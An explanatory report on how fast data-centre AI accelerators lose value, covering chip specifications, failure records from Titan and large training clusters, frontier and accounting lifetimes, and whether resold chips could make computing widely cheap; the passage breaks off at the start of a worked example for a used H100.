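# Used AI accelerators: how fast they lose value, and whether retired data-centre chips could make computing cheap for many

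## AI accelerators and the argument that retired ones will make computing cheap

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) from the American company Nvidia, a descendant of the chips that draw images in video games. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. (Counting in "H100-equivalents" lets a faster chip stand for several H100s and a slower one for a fraction.)

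Owners eventually replace these chips, often while they still work, and some of the old ones go up for sale. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered a decommissioned supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100s in 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Several writers expect far more used chips to follow, enough to make computing cheap for people who cannot afford it now. Whether they are right depends on what the chips do, how they age and who ends up with them.

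### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, a computer performs multiplications and additions using billions of weights. Each multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a FLOP. Most of these operations do not depend on one another's results, so a chip can do thousands at once. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of varied instructions well. An accelerator is much less flexible but has many more arithmetic units working in parallel.

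Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. A large run takes weeks and uses many chips, which have to exchange results throughout.

Inference means running the trained model with its weights fixed, usually while a user waits for an answer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide the work into two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. This resembles training, and the chip's arithmetic usually limits the speed. In "decode", the model produces its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again, along with a store of intermediate results that grows with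 the length of the conversation. Memory limits the speed of this phase because the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

Slow old chips are better suited to inference that doesn't need an immediate response than to running a chatbot. Someone who wants a hundred thousand documents summarised by Monday, for example, does not mind if each summary takes a minute.

### Four properties that decide what an old chip is good for

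Arithmetic speed, the figure most prominent in advertisements, is how many FLOP a chip can do per second. Accelerators reach hundreds of trillions of FLOP per second, or hundreds of TFLOP/s. Arithmetic speed matters most for training and prefill.

Memory size determines which models fit. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes (GB). Holding it takes nine of the smaller V100s, two H100s, or one B200, and processing text requires additional memory. Developers can save space by storing parameters in 8 or even 4 bits, though this usually lowers quality somewhat. Newer chips can also calculate directly in these shorter formats. Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and a 4-bit version with the B200.

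Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, limits how fast it can decode. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If the chip reads the whole model for each token, a V100, at 900 GB per second, can give a single user at most 56 tokens per second. The same calculation gives a limit of about 209 for an H100. Operators get much more total output by serving many users in one batch, because each read of the weights then produces a token for each user.

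The largest models now normally need several linked chips, because they far exceed the memory of any single device (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Before large language models, Ma and Patterson write, inference in data centres usually ran on one chip. Now the pieces of a model sit on several chips that exchange small, frequent messages, and the delay of each message can matter more than the capacity of the link.

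The table compares four Nvidia chips, one each from the Volta, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations. The next generation is Rubin. All the figures are for the "SXM" variants, which are modules that plug into a special server board with fast links. Nvidia also made the V100 as a card for ordinary servers, with a link that runs at 32 GB per second instead of 300.

| Chip | Year | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic speed (16-bit) | Links | Maximum power |
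|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 300 GB/s | 300 W |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 1,555 or 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | about 7,750 GB/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

The specifications are Nvidia's own, from its V100 datasheet (2019), A100 datasheet (2021), H100 product page and carbon-footprint summary for an eight-chip B200 board. For the two newest chips, Nvidia lists speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a model and doubles the listed speed. The table halves those speeds to make the rows comparable.

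A chip's age depends on the date it is counted from, and sources differ on that date. Nvidia's chart dates the V100 to 2017, while Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who study used V100s, count from May 2018. For the B200, the specification database HMC Tech gives 18 March 2024, the day Nvidia announced it, while the hardware seller Exxact (2025) gives 2025.

From the V100 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose 18-fold, but memory bandwidth rose less than ninefold and link speed rose sixfold. Ma and Patterson describe the same pattern between 2012 and 2022, when the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold and their bandwidth only 17-fold. An old chip is therefore less far behind at decode than it is in arithmetic speed.

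New chips also draw more power, so their advantage per watt is smaller than their advantage per chip. Per watt, a B200 offers about 5.4 times the arithmetic of a V100 and about 2.6 times the bandwidth. These ratios use the rated power of the chip alone. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the B200's draw at roughly 1.7 kilowatts including everything around the chip.

### Owning a chip, renting one, and buying its output

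A person can get the computing needed to use an AI model in three ways, and cheap used chips affect each differently.

An owner pays for the chip up front and must also supply a server, electricity, cooling and repairs, but can run anything on it and sell it later. A renter pays by the hour for each accelerator, and the provider supplies and maintains the hardware. The provider may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a neocloud, a smaller company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out accelerators. Even well-funded AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

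Most people do neither and instead buy a model's output, by subscription or by the token. Cao and colleagues quote prices from one seller, Together AI, of $0.10 per million tokens for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and $0.88 for one with 70 billion. At the lower price, a person who used a million tokens every day would pay about $37 a year. That is less than the roughly $60 that a used 16 GB V100 cost in March 2026 when bought in bulk and without a server.

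So people need a reason besides cheap tokens to own an accelerator, and some have one. Owners and renters can train their own models, alter existing ones and keep their work private. Customers who buy tokens get the models the seller offers, on the seller's terms. Retired chips can also help people who never buy one, since a company may fill a data centre with used accelerators and pass on part of the saving through lower rents or token prices.

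### The argument in six premises

The argument that retired accelerators will make computing cheap has a hopeful version and a worried one, which share most of their steps. Muffett, in *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 1*, recalls that Sun Microsystems sold servers to investment banks for about a million dollars each. After the financial crash of 2007–08, bankrupt banks' servers sold cheaply at auction and took customers away from Sun's new ones. Muffett expects Microsoft's and Meta's H100s to reach eBay too, perhaps within a decade, and eventually to let someone in "a metaphorical garage" train a model from scratch. On this view, rules that rely on large models being out of ordinary people's reach will be effective for only a few more years.

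Cory Doctorow hopes for something similar in *The AI that we'll have after AI* (Pluralistic, 2025). He thinks the AI boom is a bubble and that its collapse will leave useful salvage, including "cheap GPUs bought out of bankruptcy for pennies on the dollar", skilled people looking for work, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But he also puts the working life of these GPUs at only two to three years, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of salvaging them.

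Cao and colleagues tried the idea by building a cluster of 128 V100 GPUs entirely from secondhand parts. They named it the DumpsterCluster and ran language models on it for a year. They expect data centres to phase out many of their GPUs about every three years, sending millions to market in each cycle.

Getting from retired chips to wide access takes six premises. The conclusion needs all of them, though some could hold in part.

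1. *Data centres will retire accelerators in large numbers while they still work.* Electricity gives them a reason to. Where a site has a fixed supply of power, an old chip takes up watts that a newer one would turn into more computing, a point that Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) makes about each new generation. But an owner can also leave the old chips running. Amazon's cloud business keeps older Nvidia chips in service beside newer ones, Technology Magazine (2026) reports. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, said in April 2026 that the company's prices for Ampere chips had gone up during 2025, according to PC Gamer. Nobody hurries to unplug a machine whose rent is rising.

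2. *Owners will sell most of the retired chips, instead of keeping them, scrapping them or having them tied up by contract.* Here a handful of companies matter more than everyone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the count of Epoch AI. If those five prefer the shredder, the supply will be small whatever the others do. Resale also takes preparation. Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues that operators have to plan a chip's next life before they first install it, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*. And Muffett allows that governments might order the destruction of old chips to keep them from the public.

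3. *The chips will sell cheaply.* Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months, by Princeton CITP's reckoning, and each one lowers what a buyer will pay for the last. Strong demand can outweigh that. Prices of five-year-old A100 servers on China's black market tripled, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The supercomputer on eBay works out at about $6,200 for each A100 with its share of the servers, and that is an asking price.

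4. *The chips will be cheap to run.* A chip that costs nothing can still be a bad bargain if its electricity, housing and repairs cost more than its output is worth. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s made economic sense only where electricity was inexpensive. There is some tension with the hope for low prices, because buyers pay less for a chip precisely when it is costly to run.

5. *The chips will train or run models that matter.* This depends heavily on which models one has in mind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to some 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By arithmetic speed, all 9,600 A100s in the eBay listing come to about 3,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of that. They could not keep up with the largest training runs. Running a good open-weight model is a much lower bar, but it requires that developers go on releasing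 such models and that the models fit in the memory of old chips.

6. *People who lack access today will gain it, and some of them will do harm.* The buyers may turn out to be companies that already have plenty of computing. When the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, it reported requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Those are not orders from a garage. Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a useful distinction in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which deals with getting more out of each unit of computing. Such gains have an "access effect", in that more people can reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in that those who already spend heavily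 reach a higher one. In their model the largest investor gets a new capability first, dangerous ones included, and has moved further ahead by the time smaller actors catch up. Cheaper hardware might work in much the same way. As for harm, a would-be wrongdoer may lack skill or materials more than computing, or may already be able to rent all the computing the plan requires. Governments could also step in: Muffett, in *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, expects regulators to treat an individual with "too much" computing power as a risk to society, much as they once put export controls on games consoles.

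## How long an accelerator lasts: physical, frontier and accounting lifetimes

Published figures for how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to about ten, largely because they measure different things. *Physical life* is the time until a chip fails. *Frontier life* is the time from a chip design's release to its last use in training one of the largest models of the day. *Accounting life* is the number of years over which a chip's owner spreads its cost in the owner's accounts.

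These lifetimes are easy to confuse. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives the chips a useful life of one to three years "due to rapid technological obsolescence and physical wear", and contrasts this with the five to six years in company accounts. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also arrives at about three years, according to Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*. But Brightman means economic life, the time during which running a chip earns more than stopping or replacing it, and thinks the hardware can physically run much longer. The difference is crucial for anyone hoping to buy used chips, because owners can sell chips they have outgrown only if the chips still work.

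### Failure rates and survival

If 5% of the working chips in a fleet fail each year, whatever their age, about 86% survive for three years and 74% for six, and the average life is 20 years (1 divided by 0.05). The problem with this calculation is that it assumes the failure rate doesn't change as chips age.

Engineers call the failure rate at age *a* the hazard, *h(a)*. The share of chips still working at that age is

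S(a) = exp(−∫₀ᵃ h(u) du),

so survival depends on the hazard at every age along the way. The hazard of many machines follows a "bathtub curve", high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which has to plan for repairs in space, writes it as a sum of three parts:

h(a) = h₀ + h₁·e^(−a/τ) + h₂·(a/η)^(β−1).

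Here h₀ is the constant risk of random faults. The h₁ term is the risk from early defects, which fades over a time τ, and the h₂ term is the risk from wear, which grows with age when β is above 1. A company that counts failures during a new cluster's first months learns about random faults and early defects, but almost nothing about wear.

For hard disks, the first-year failure rate can be a poor guide to lifespan. In a Google fleet, 1.7% of disks failed in their first year, but the annual rate had passed 8.6% by the third, according to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026). If the first-year rate had stayed constant, the average disk would have lasted 59 years.

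### Titan's 18,688 GPUs

The fullest public record of how GPUs age comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each node.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan had one failure a week in its first years, whereas its operators had projected one a day. Even if every one of those failures had been a dead GPU, under 0.3% of the GPUs would have failed each year, which implies an average life of about 360 years. GPU failures began to climb in July 2015. At the worst point, after three and a half years in service, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, a rate at which 23% of its nodes would fail in a year.

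Zimmer and colleagues attribute the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the GPU chip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* identifies the fault as silver sulfide corroding a resistor. The part was hard to repair and Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, but the laboratory found or commissioned enough replacements to swap about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. It replaced the GPUs that Nvidia's models predicted were most likely to fail.

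Heat had a lot to do with which of Titan's GPUs failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability was closely related to how the system was cooled and how the laboratory scheduled jobs. GPUs high in a rack, farther from the cold air, failed sooner. Two used cards of the same model and age can therefore last for quite different lengths of time, and a buyer will rarely know where in a rack a card was installed.

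*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, often at around three and a half years. The other 15,099, or 78%, had not failed when last observed. These observations are "censored", meaning they show only that a GPU lasted at least that long. An average lifetime calculated from the failed GPUs alone would therefore be much too short. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed.

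Location again made a large difference among the survivors. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled third of each cabinet were working after three years. After six years, more than 90% were working in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest.

### A depreciation rate taken from Titan

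Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI could affect the world economy, uses Titan's record to assume that computing hardware is lost at a rate of 0.3 a year. According to its appendix, Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That implies a rate of 1/2.8, or 0.36, which the appendix gives as "≈ 0.3".

A steady rate of 0.3 a year looks too high for wear. It would leave 41% of chips after three years and 17% after six. Dividing the 4,220 failures that Min and colleagues count by the 100,000 GPU-years in the Oak Ridge study gives about 4% a year. This is a crude average over good and bad years, and it understates the failure rate because the laboratory removed many suspect GPUs before they could fail. Counting all 9,500 replaced GPUs as additional failures would still raise the rate only to about 14%.

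The same rate leaves out obsolescence, the value a chip loses when better chips appear. GATE's main text attributes the 30% to both physical degradation and technological progress, but the calculation uses only failures. This is partly defensible in a model that tracks how much arithmetic the world's chips can do, since an old chip does as many FLOP per year after Nvidia releases a new one as it did before. But the Titan data provide no basis for using 30% as an estimate of how fast a chip's price falls, even if that figure turned out to be about right.

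### Interruptions are not dead chips

Much of what the public knows about newer accelerators comes from companies training large models. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. GPUs or their memory caused about half of them, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. At that rate, there would be roughly 9 GPU-related interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. This figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show that 9% of the GPUs die each year.

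But the count is of stoppages, including those that a restart can fix. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs must stay in step, so one fault halts the whole job. The size of the job also makes failures seem more frequent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, which is about 29 failures a year from all causes for every 100 GPUs.

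Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, also list the causes for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. It suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links, including some GPUs | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
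| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Corrupted numbers | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Everything else | 169 | 24.9% |

With the usual eight GPUs per server, the faults listed under GPU memory and GPU arithmetic come to about three a year for every 100 GPUs. Some servers fail repeatedly. Meta's engineers traced all 37 cases of corrupted numbers to seven servers.

Many of these faults leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a way to resume training on the same machines, cites two counts. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and only a replacement ends a chip's life.

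In Lablup's own data, 504 B200s in South Korea had 17 failure events in 55 days, a rate of 22 a year for every 100 GPUs. Ten of the 17 produced an Nvidia error code, and the listed remedy for each code is to reset the GPU, reboot the server or restart the program. Similarly, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer lost only 320 GPU-hours of useful work across all its GPUs in two and a half years of records. IBM, however, saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Those rates imply an average of 20 to 50 months between failures, but a machine can last longer than that because it can be repaired and returned to use.

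New clusters can also fail more often at first than they do later. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of the BlueLM language model cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. Meta more than halved the training-failure rate on its new AMD MI350X chips from its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). A first-year failure rate can therefore be too high a guide to later years, because it includes defects that engineers will soon fix, or too low, because it misses wear that has yet to start.

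### Chips that have lasted

No H100 is five years old yet, so evidence about long lives must come from older designs. GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years, busy 85 to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Oak Ridge ran Titan's successor, Summit, with more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. Cao and colleagues ran a cluster of 128 secondhand V100s and lost one GPU in a year.

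Goedecke also cites statements from cloud companies. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in how long chips are thought to last, and neither statement includes the number of chips that failed.

Newer chips may age worse. They draw much more power, and heat made Titan's cards fail fastest. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s with 96 GB of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The H100s' larger memory may explain much of that difference.

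### Where "three years at most" comes from

This evidence conflicts with a widely repeated claim that data-centre GPUs die within three years, which Goedecke traced to a single remark. In October 2024 an anonymous investor who posts as Tech Fund shared a screenshot quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. With constant high utilisation for a year or two, the architect said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". This was a guess, and the architect gave no failure rate to support it. Goedecke infers from the format that the remark came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. If so, the architect had a financial incentive to sound knowledgeable.

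Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* then turned the guess into a typical lifespan of one to two years, three at the most, at utilisation rates of 60 to 70%. In the original, "a year or two" described the period of heavy use. The article did warn that its writers could not verify the source. A year later Kshirsagar wrote that "technical analyses have converged" on one to three years, but cited only the same unnamed architect as evidence of physical failure.

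Supercomputers that ran their GPUs hard for six years are much stronger evidence than the anonymous architect's guess, though the guess could still be right about some particular group of chips. If it were right in general, there would be few working used accelerators, because most would fail before their owners wanted to replace them.

### Frontier life

A chip can stop being good enough for the largest training runs long before it breaks. For each commercial chip design, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when published.

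It is hard to tell whether a chip design's most recent frontier model will be its last. Among designs from the V100 onwards, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were no longer than seven months. Epoch therefore treated a design as no longer used for frontier models once seven months had passed without a new one, and left out designs with a more recent frontier model.

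The five qualifying designs from the V100 onwards had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, so frontier lives have become longer, at least in this small sample. Epoch could not identify the chips used for 24 of 88 frontier models, though it judged that only nine of those could affect the result.

Developers usually publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the measured lives slightly too long. The method also leaves out designs still in use, which makes the measured lives too short if those designs turn out to be the long-lived ones, just as ignoring surviving GPUs would have distorted the Titan figures.

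A design's frontier life starts on its release date. If the design reaches the median of 3.9 years, someone who buys the chip 18 months after release can expect only about 2.4 years at the frontier. Owners can then move the chip to less demanding work, such as inference. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) predicts that old accelerators will keep some value well after newer chips have overtaken them. The median is therefore a reasonable guide to when a design becomes available for other jobs, but a poor guide to when owners will sell their chips.

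### Accounting life

When a company buys chips, it does not count the whole price as a cost in that year. It spreads the price over the years in which it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. Most large companies use the "straight-line" method, which charges an equal amount each year. For $10 billion of chips that will be worth nothing at the end, the choice of accounting life has these effects:

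| Accounting life | Cost charged each year | Value left in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.33 billion | $0 |
| 4 years | $2.50 billion | $2.50 billion |
| 5 years | $2.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 6 years | $1.67 billion | $5.00 billion |

A company that depreciates $10 billion of chips over six years instead of three reports $1.67 billion more profit before tax in each of the first three years, and $1.67 billion less in each of the next three. The total cost is the same either way. But if the company buys more chips every year, the lower charges on new chips outweigh the higher charges on old ones, and reported profits stay higher for as long as purchases keep growing.

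Between 2020 and 2024 many large technology companies lengthened the accounting lives of their servers and networking equipment, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate again. By April 2026 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were all using lives of roughly five or six years, Tully reports. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the same range for the chips, servers and networking gear in the company's cloud business in that year's letter to shareholders.

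American accounting rules allow such differences. Each company must estimate how long it expects to use its own equipment, so two companies with similar chips may report different lifetimes and both comply. The rules treat a later change as a revised estimate, not an admission of error. They also don't require equal charges each year. National Law Review points out that larger charges in the early years may be more realistic for equipment that loses most of its resale value quickly.

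### Burry's $176 billion

On 10 November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by using long accounting lives. He thinks the real replacement cycle is two to three years. He estimates that accounting lives of that length would lower the companies' combined earnings for 2026 to 2028 by $176 billion.

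The estimate, about $59 billion a year, is plausible if one accepts its premise. Shortening the depreciation period from six years to three adds $1.67 billion a year for every $10 billion of new chips, so a gap that large would require about $350 billion of recently bought hardware. Tully cites a Bloomberg estimate that capital spending on AI will reach $650 billion in 2026, and Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure will go to computing hardware. Together, these figures imply hardware purchases of about $390 billion in 2026, which would be enough to produce the gap.

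Burry's premise is the weak part of his argument. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last and stay busy. Jassy, whose company Amazon buys the chips, gives a similar figure of five to six years. Neither company is neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Amazon wants its cloud business to look profitable, but both have usage records that Burry lacks.

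The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Proof that a five-year-old chip still works would refute the unnamed architect but not Burry, who could answer that the chip earns too little to justify its place in the data centre. The prices customers pay for old chips are better evidence on that point. CoreWeave's prices for Ampere chips rose in 2025, when the design was five years old, which counts against a two- to three-year life. That evidence would be weaker if the computing shortage that pushed prices up ended.

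Kshirsagar takes Burry's complaint further and calls long accounting lives a subsidy that lets the hyperscalers and their partners underprice AI services while they lock in customers. If Microsoft spends $40 billion in a year on computing hardware, it would record about $6.5 billion a year in depreciation on a six-year schedule and $13 billion on a three-year schedule. But Microsoft has to pay the $40 billion in either case, so the longer schedule does not supply any cash for discounts. It can make the AI business look healthier and so make money easier to raise, which may well matter.

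### What a schedule reveals about future sales

An accounting life is a company's own forecast of how long it will use its equipment, and auditors can ask for the evidence behind it. When Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers, it told investors that it expected to stop using them sooner. A six-year schedule for chips that enter service in 2025 implies that the owner expects to run them until about 2031. A prediction that large numbers of H100s will be resold within three years of purchase therefore contradicts the forecasts of the companies that own most of them.

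A chip can still work after its value in the accounts reaches zero. Google's eight-year-old TPUs have lasted longer than any depreciation schedule in the table. An owner may run a fully depreciated chip for as long as its work is worth at least the cost of its electricity and upkeep, or may scrap it without ever offering it for sale.

The depreciation schedule affects how an early sale looks in the accounts. Suppose a company buys chips for $10 billion and sells them after three years for $3 billion. On a six-year schedule, the chips are still valued at $5 billion when they are sold, so the company must report a loss of $2 billion. If it had used a three-year schedule, their book value would be zero and the same sale would produce a gain of $3 billion. The company receives the same cash either way, but a manager who has to explain a loss to shareholders may prefer to keep the chips running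 until a sale would no longer produce one.

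## Economic depreciation: why a working chip loses value

Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value as it ages. It depends on what buyers will pay rather than on the asset's accounting life, which the company has some freedom to choose.

Hulten and Wykoff (1980), in *Economic Depreciation and the Taxation of Structures in United States Manufacturing Industries*, estimated economic depreciation from a survey of more than 7,000 owners of buildings. They write q(s, t) for the price at date t of an asset that is s years old. Economic depreciation is then

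D(s, t) = q(s, t) − q(s+1, t),

the difference in price, on the same date, between an asset of one age and a similar asset a year older.

Comparing the prices of chips of different ages on a single date keeps general price changes out of the comparison. Suppose three-year-old chips sell for $10,000 this year. Next year, three-year-old chips sell for $12,000 and four-year-old ones for $9,000. Someone who held a chip for that year lost $1,000. The chip depreciated by $3,000, the difference between next year's two prices, but a general price rise of $2,000 offset part of that. *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right* (Hulten, 2008) divides every yearly price change into these two parts, ageing and revaluation.

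Machines lose value with age through both wear and obsolescence. *Implications of Geometric Cohort Depreciation* separates the two with a thought experiment in which one of last year's machines is stored, unused, in an ideal vault that keeps out dust, moisture and oxygen. If it sells for less today than this year's new machine, the whole gap is due to obsolescence. The closest real equivalent is roughly an H100 that has sat in its box since 2022. Comparing its price with that of a heavily used H100 of the same age would show how much value is lost to wear.

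Secondhand prices also come only from assets that survived to be sold. Hulten and Wykoff corrected for this by multiplying each price by the estimated chance that a building of that age was still in use. For factories, the correction raised the depreciation rate from 1.45% to 4.09% a year. Listings of used chips have the same bias because they leave out chips that have failed.

### The valuation formula

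Hulten and Wykoff start from the principle that, in a competitive market, an asset's price equals the present value of what it will earn over the rest of its life. For an accelerator, that gives

V = Σₖ₌₁ᵀ S(k) · 8,760 · (u·Rₖ − c) / (1 + r)ᵏ.

Rₖ is the expected rental price per hour in year k, and u is utilisation, the share of hours that customers pay for. The running cost per hour is c. S(k) is the chance that the chip still works in year k, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The discount rate r is the annual return that investors demand for an investment this risky. The chip's economic life ends in year T, the last year in which u·Rₖ exceeds c.

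What the owner originally paid does not appear in the formula. Nor does the chip's value in the accounts.

A chip loses value under this formula even if nothing goes wrong. If it will earn $5,000 a year after costs for six more years, it is worth $30,000 today (ignoring interest) and $25,000 next year, because only five years of income remain.

Wear lowers S(k) and may raise c through repairs. Chips come close to what Hulten calls the "one-hoss shay" pattern, in which an asset keeps its full capacity until it is retired. A fleet still loses capacity gradually, because its chips do not all fail or retire at once.

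Obsolescence lowers R, because a new generation of chips makes computing cheaper to produce. Hulten explains that the price of the output then falls, so old equipment earns less and is retired sooner. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of when data centres should replace hardware, gives release prices of $9,500 for a 16 GB V100 in 2017 and $44,250 for a B200 in 2024. Between the two, the price per TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic fell from $76 to about $20. At the B200's rate, a V100's arithmetic is worth at most about $2,500, and its small memory and electricity use lower that figure further.

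Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* attributes most of the fall in GPU values to obsolescence and little of it to failure. It notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired three old Nvidia designs, the K80, P100 and P40, seven to nine years after their launch. Ornn has a reason to stress how unpredictable obsolescence is, because it recommends that data centres buy financial products to cover the risk. But the long service lives of Jean Zay's GPUs and Titan's better-cooled ones support its claim about failure.

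Demand also affects R, and can raise or lower it. The clearest example is the trained model, an asset that cannot wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models sold on the marketplace OpenRouter. A leading model lost 96% of its share of revenue in its first year, mostly to newer rivals. Yet the typical leading model still on sale after a year brought in only 8% less money than before, because the marketplace's total revenue had grown about twelvefold. Chips lose ground to rivals much more slowly than models do, so a smaller rise in demand can sustain their rents.

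The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argues that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago because better models produce more valuable output on the same chip. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* suggests that this may not last, because much of the demand came from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and equally useful inventions may not keep arriving.

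We have some reasons to share that doubt. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Both can happen if each chip produces enough extra tokens to make up for the lower price. But Phillips thinks AI companies are increasingly selling below cost, in which case investors are paying part of the rent and could stop. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that by December 2026, brokers were describing AI start-ups that had rented more servers than they needed.

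### A worked example

Take a used H100, already installed in a data centre, with these assumptions:

- The rent is $2.40 an hour in the coming year. This is the middle of the range for one-year contracts in April 2026 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.
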